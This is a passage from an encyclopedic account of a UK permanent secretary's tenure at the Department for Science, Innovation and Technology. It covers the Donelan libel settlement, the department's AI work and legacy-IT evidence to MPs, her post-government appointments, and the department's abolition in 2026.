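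The Commons Business and Trade Committee wanted to take the shortfall scheme away from the Post Office, Williams writes in *Discrete topics relevant to all schemes*, a chapter of the same Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry volume. He disagreed because he saw little benefit in putting the department in charge of offers when it already had the final say in complex cases. He recommended an independent senior lawyer to push the claims forward.

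### The Donelan settlement

The second dispute began in October 2023, when Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote to UK Research and Innovation, the research funding body that DSIT oversaw. She objected to the membership of an advisory group on equality and diversity, accused two academics of sharing extremist views, and posted the letter on X. One of the academics, Professor Kate Sang of Heriot-Watt University, complained of libel. In March 2024 Donelan withdrew the accusation and accepted that Sang was not an extremist or a supporter of Hamas.

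DSIT paid Sang £15,000 without admitting liability and spent more than £19,000 on legal costs, bringing the total above £34,000. Munby, who had approved the payment as accounting officer, answered questions about it from a House of Lords committee on 12 March and wrote about it to Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow science secretary.

The department argued that Donelan had been acting as a minister, and that governments of different parties had long paid for ministers' legal support in such cases. It also said that settling early would cost taxpayers less than a long court case, even if it won.

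Critics replied that posting on X was not ministerial work. A secretary of state has good reason to write to a public body about its appointments, but Donelan could have done so privately, and her post made the accusation public. On this view, she should have paid for the consequences herself.

The justification for the payment was that the department faced a liability of its own. If so, DSIT was limiting its own losses as well as helping its minister, and £15,000 was probably a sensible price, because defending a libel case to trial can cost many times that. The argument is weaker on propriety, another of the accounting officer's tests, because a settlement can be good value and still spare a minister a bill that she ought to share. The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether Donelan or the department was liable.

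## Building the science and technology department, and leaving government

Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, mainly by combining BEIS's research and innovation work with digital policy from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Munby already knew the research side, because UK Research and Innovation had been one of her public bodies at BEIS. In Civil Service World's *'Culture matters a lot'* (2023), an end-of-year interview, she named AI, online safety and geospatial data as the areas new to her.

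She planned to focus mainly on culture in the department's second year. She wanted staff to "think big, take risk, and move fast", and to keep learning, because in a field like AI "last year's strategy looks out of date by March". Most of this was aspiration, but DSIT did bring in more than 100 people on secondment in its first year. She had reservations about taking risks with services the public depends on, and these became more relevant in 2024, when DSIT took over the government's website.

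### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

DSIT organised the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where governments and AI companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. At the same time, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute within DSIT to test such models for dangerous abilities. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

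Ministers decided to hold the summit and found the institute, and Munby ran the department that did the work. A month later, in comments to Civil Service World, she praised her staff for organising the summit and recruiting "the world's leading constellation of AI safety experts", but gave no names or numbers.

She did not say in the interview how dangerous she thought advanced AI might be. The subject did not come up on 30 January 2025 either, when she gave evidence to MPs on the Public Accounts Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The committee was examining the government's own use of AI, and nobody asked her about the institute, its budget or the risks from the most advanced models.

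She came closest to the subject in two brief answers at the end. The chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked how the law could keep up with the technology. Munby mentioned a consultation on copyright, referred him to a white paper from before the election and called the problem "a real challenge". Another MP asked for one sentence on the lessons of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose capable, low-cost model had just surprised the industry. She replied: "The opportunity is even bigger than we thought." Her own opinions cannot be inferred from her ministers' speeches.

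### The second expansion

Days after Labour won the election of July 2024, the new government announced that three units would move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT:

- the Government Digital Service (GDS), which ran the GOV.UK website and built other shared digital services
- the Central Digital and Data Office, which set digital strategy and led the civil service's digital profession
- the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which built and piloted AI tools for public services

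In the talks that officials hold with the opposition before an election, Labour had told Munby and Cat Little, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, that a change was likely. The transfer took most of a year. DSIT took over supervision of the units on 1 September 2024, but their budgets were to follow on 1 April 2025 and their staff on 1 June, a few weeks before Munby left.

In January 2025 DSIT merged all three into one organisation and kept the name GDS. The new GDS also absorbed DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption unit, according to *update a blueprint for modern digital government*, a briefing by the law firm Burges Salmon. Munby was recruiting a government chief digital officer, at second permanent secretary level, to lead the new GDS.

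Before the merger, the Cabinet Office handled the public sector's use of AI, and DSIT handled AI policy for the rest of the economy. In March 2024 the National Audit Office found that the draft strategy for public sector AI did not establish which department was in charge. Munby told the Public Accounts Committee that the merger had "pretty comprehensively addressed" the confusion.

She gave three reasons for putting AI policy and the government's own use of AI in one department. First, public bodies and companies face many of the same problems, such as how to use AI fairly and explain its decisions, so the government can test standards on itself before recommending them to industry. DSIT was already turning some of the government's internal work on AI cybersecurity into a voluntary commitment for companies. Second, the government is an enormous customer, and if it buys AI badly, it holds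 back the British companies its policy is meant to help. Third, AI experts were scarce and the field was changing fast, so she saw a benefit in having "one throat to choke", a single body to hold responsible.

Munby acknowledged that any reorganisation also has drawbacks. This one had moved the digital units away from the Cabinet Office teams working on civil service reform, and she and Little had to keep the two connected. She thought political support mattered more than structure. In her experience, "really clear political sponsorship" made cross-government change work, but she said earlier governments had not given it to digital reform for long enough.

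### Evidence on the government's use of AI

#### Transparency and spending checks

Departments have to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. Luke Charters, a Labour MP, pointed out that the government had hundreds of AI contracts but only 33 published records. Munby agreed that there should be more and expected another 20 or so in February. Charters then asked twice whether there had been too little transparency about a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions used on benefit claimants' letters, and both times she said only that a record was coming.

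The register grew from seven records in March 2024 to 33 by the time of the hearing. But according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*, ten of the 33 had been volunteered just two days earlier by councils, which the requirement did not cover.

Later figures conflict. In July 2025 a DSIT minister put the total at over 70 in a written answer to Parliament (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*). In November another DSIT minister put it at "over 36" (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). A register like this should not shrink, so the lower figure was probably out of date or counted only some of the records.

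Munby described guidance as the carrot and spending controls as the stick. Departments need central approval for digital projects above a certain cost. Under the strengthened process, officials identify the proposals that involve AI and examine high-risk ones more closely, particularly tools used in decisions. For example, a department that wanted software to choose which benefit claims to investigate would have to defend the plan to people outside the department before spending the money. By June 2025 officials were also checking whether AI projects complied with the transparency standard, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). The checks apply to new spending above the threshold, so they could miss cheap tools and those already in use.

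#### Fewer projects, at larger scale

Charters also asked about A-cubed, a pilot meant to help steer jobseekers into work. The Department for Work and Pensions had celebrated its AI pilots in its annual report and then scrapped this one. Munby did not know the details, but said it is right to close a pilot that adds no value, since "the point of test and learn is to actually learn". She admitted that officials sometimes use AI for its own sake.

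Munby preferred "fewer things done at more scale". She expected the whole civil service to use Humphrey, a set of AI tools for tasks such as analysing consultation responses and taking minutes. Departments would lead most other projects and could move at different speeds (Dunton, 2025, *Departments 'can go at own pace' with AI adoption, perm sec says*).

The difficulty is deciding which tools to share. Munby's example was Caddy, which helps advisers find information while they deal with a member of the public. The incubator was testing it with Citizens Advice, and similar products already existed elsewhere in government. Officials still had to work out whether call centres in different departments needed the same tool. They would have to do this for many more tools before the aim of "fewer things" became a programme.

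#### Old systems and data first

Munby's main point was that the government had to repair its old computer systems and clean up its data first, because it could not "just layer the AI on" to what it already had. She thought there would be only a few exceptions, such as a chatbot to help people search GOV.UK's 700,000 pages.

David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, told the committee that departments had identified 72 systems with the highest risk of serious failure, and that about 51 had plans for repair or replacement. The number of systems in this category had still risen, because others had aged into it faster than departments could fix them. Departments had also sometimes failed to use repair money for repairs. Knott blamed the government's practice of funding a technology project for a few years and then leaving the system to decay for decades.

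Munby thought incentives were the main obstacle to sharing data. The department that hands over data takes the legal risk, while the benefit goes to the department that receives it. It can therefore be rational for a department to refuse even when sharing would help the public. This suggests that new software alone would not solve the problem.

### The committee's criticisms and progress by 2026

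The Public Accounts Committee published *Use of AI in Government* on 26 March 2025, three weeks after the news that Munby was leaving. The MPs welcomed the merger but were "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over other departments. They noted that 21 of the 72 worst systems still had no funding for repairs. They also found that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk, and that DSIT had no systematic way to collect lessons from AI pilots.

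They were also sceptical about its plans to recruit specialists. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled, and technical architects earned about £30,000 a year less there than in the private sector.

Some of these problems were older than DSIT, and the enlarged GDS was only two months old. The point about leverage is the most serious for Munby's case, because the merger gave DSIT more staff and expertise but no power to make another department replace its computers. Her answer had been political sponsorship, which can end when a minister or prime minister leaves.

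In June 2025, Munby's last full month, the government accepted every recommendation and set target dates, several of which it then missed. In December her successor, Emran Mian, told MPs that two measures on old technology would slip from January 2026 to May and June, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). He explained that the work was complex and that DSIT and the Treasury were building a stricter system for tracking the money. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a further letter he sent in May 2026, which gave later dates.

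| Recommendation | Target set in June 2025 | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Explain how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | Sent on 11 May 2026 |
| Publish a framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Report on digital progress in annual reports | June 2026 | December 2026 |
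| Consider placing senior digital officers in departments | June 2026 | December 2026 |

DSIT had by then closed some of its internal AI pilots to speed up the replacement of old systems, which it called "our most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Munby had recommended this order of work. DSIT also paused its strategy for buying digital technology, another area the committee had criticised.

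The share of civil servants who were digital and data specialists had barely changed. Knott had told MPs in January 2025 that it was about 5.4 percent, against a target of 6 percent for that year. In a July 2026 letter to the committee, Mian (2026) gave the figure as approximately 5 percent and the new aim as 10 percent by 2030.

### Departure and later posts

Munby told her staff in early March 2025 that she would leave that summer. Dunton reported that her reasons were mostly about timing. She wrote that "transitions work best when things are in good shape", and that by the summer DSIT would have had a year to adjust to its enlarged role and its new secretary of state, Peter Kyle. She would also have spent five years as a permanent secretary. She stayed to help finish the government's spending review. Kyle credited her with building both the original department and the enlarged one.

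Mian took over as permanent secretary. By December he was also doing the job of the government's chief digital officer, though without the title. Munby had been recruiting a separate person for that role.

Official letters give different dates for her last day, 30 June and 5 July 2025. The date matters slightly because some of the restrictions on her later work run for two years from her last day.

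These restrictions come from the Business Appointment Rules, which govern the jobs that former ministers and senior officials may take. Permanent secretaries have to wait at least three months before starting any outside role. The usual conditions then forbid them to use privileged information from their time in office or, for two years, to lobby the government for the new organisation or advise it on government bids and contracts. Munby has taken three posts under the rules:

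- **University of Manchester:** an unpaid seat on the board of governors. The university receives research money through DSIT's public bodies, but Munby had no part in individual grants. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) set the usual conditions.
- **Independent reviewer of advertising rulings:** a paid, part-time role that she took up in January 2026. When someone disputes a ruling by the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulator, she can send it back for reconsideration but cannot overturn it. The usual conditions apply here too, as set out in the Civil Service Commission's *Paid appointment with the Advertising Standards Agency* (2025).
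- **Arqiva:** a paid, part-time post as a non-executive director of the company that runs Britain's television and radio transmitters. Polus Capital, an investment firm with a stake in Arqiva, appoints her to the board.

As an extra condition of the Arqiva role, Munby may not have any contact with the government or its public bodies on the company's behalf until 30 June 2027, even if she is not lobbying. The Civil Service Commission's *Non-Executive Director, Arqiva* (2026) explains that a former permanent secretary could give the company undue influence. Arqiva depends heavily on government decisions, including whether television broadcasts through an aerial will continue beyond the mid-2030s, and has a history of lobbying on them. DSIT and the culture department thought the usual conditions were enough, but the Cabinet Office asked for the wider ban and the commission agreed.

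The commission saw little risk that the job was a reward for past favours. Munby had not dealt with Arqiva in office, and her private office had turned down a meeting with one of its partners in December 2024 without involving her. She had worked on smart meters, another part of Arqiva's business, but that was more than three years earlier. The conditions still allow her to join the board's discussions of how government policy affects the company's strategy, as she told the commission she expected to do. Her general understanding of how ministers and officials make decisions is useful there.

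### The abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The first reports left it unclear where GDS would go, as in Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The government announced the main destinations on 22 July in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026):

- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the public sector's use of AI and the AI Security Institute.
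- DCMS, with "Digital" back in its name, took GDS, telecoms and online safety.
- The business department took science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The government argued that technology and innovation underpin every industry and public service and should not be treated as separate sectors. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy and that experts were divided about the changes. Even AI policy is split, with the business department keeping the parts concerned with growth, innovation and infrastructure, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

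The new arrangement partly follows Munby's reasoning, because the Cabinet Office now has both overall AI strategy and the government's own use of AI. But she had told MPs that an AI strategy could not be separated from work on old systems and digital skills, and GDS, which is responsible for much of that work, is in a different department.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, warned that the departments taking on DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (*Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, Civil Service World, 2026). She said that two weeks after the announcement, ministers had still not confirmed where all of DSIT's teams would go (*Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, Civil Service World, 2026).
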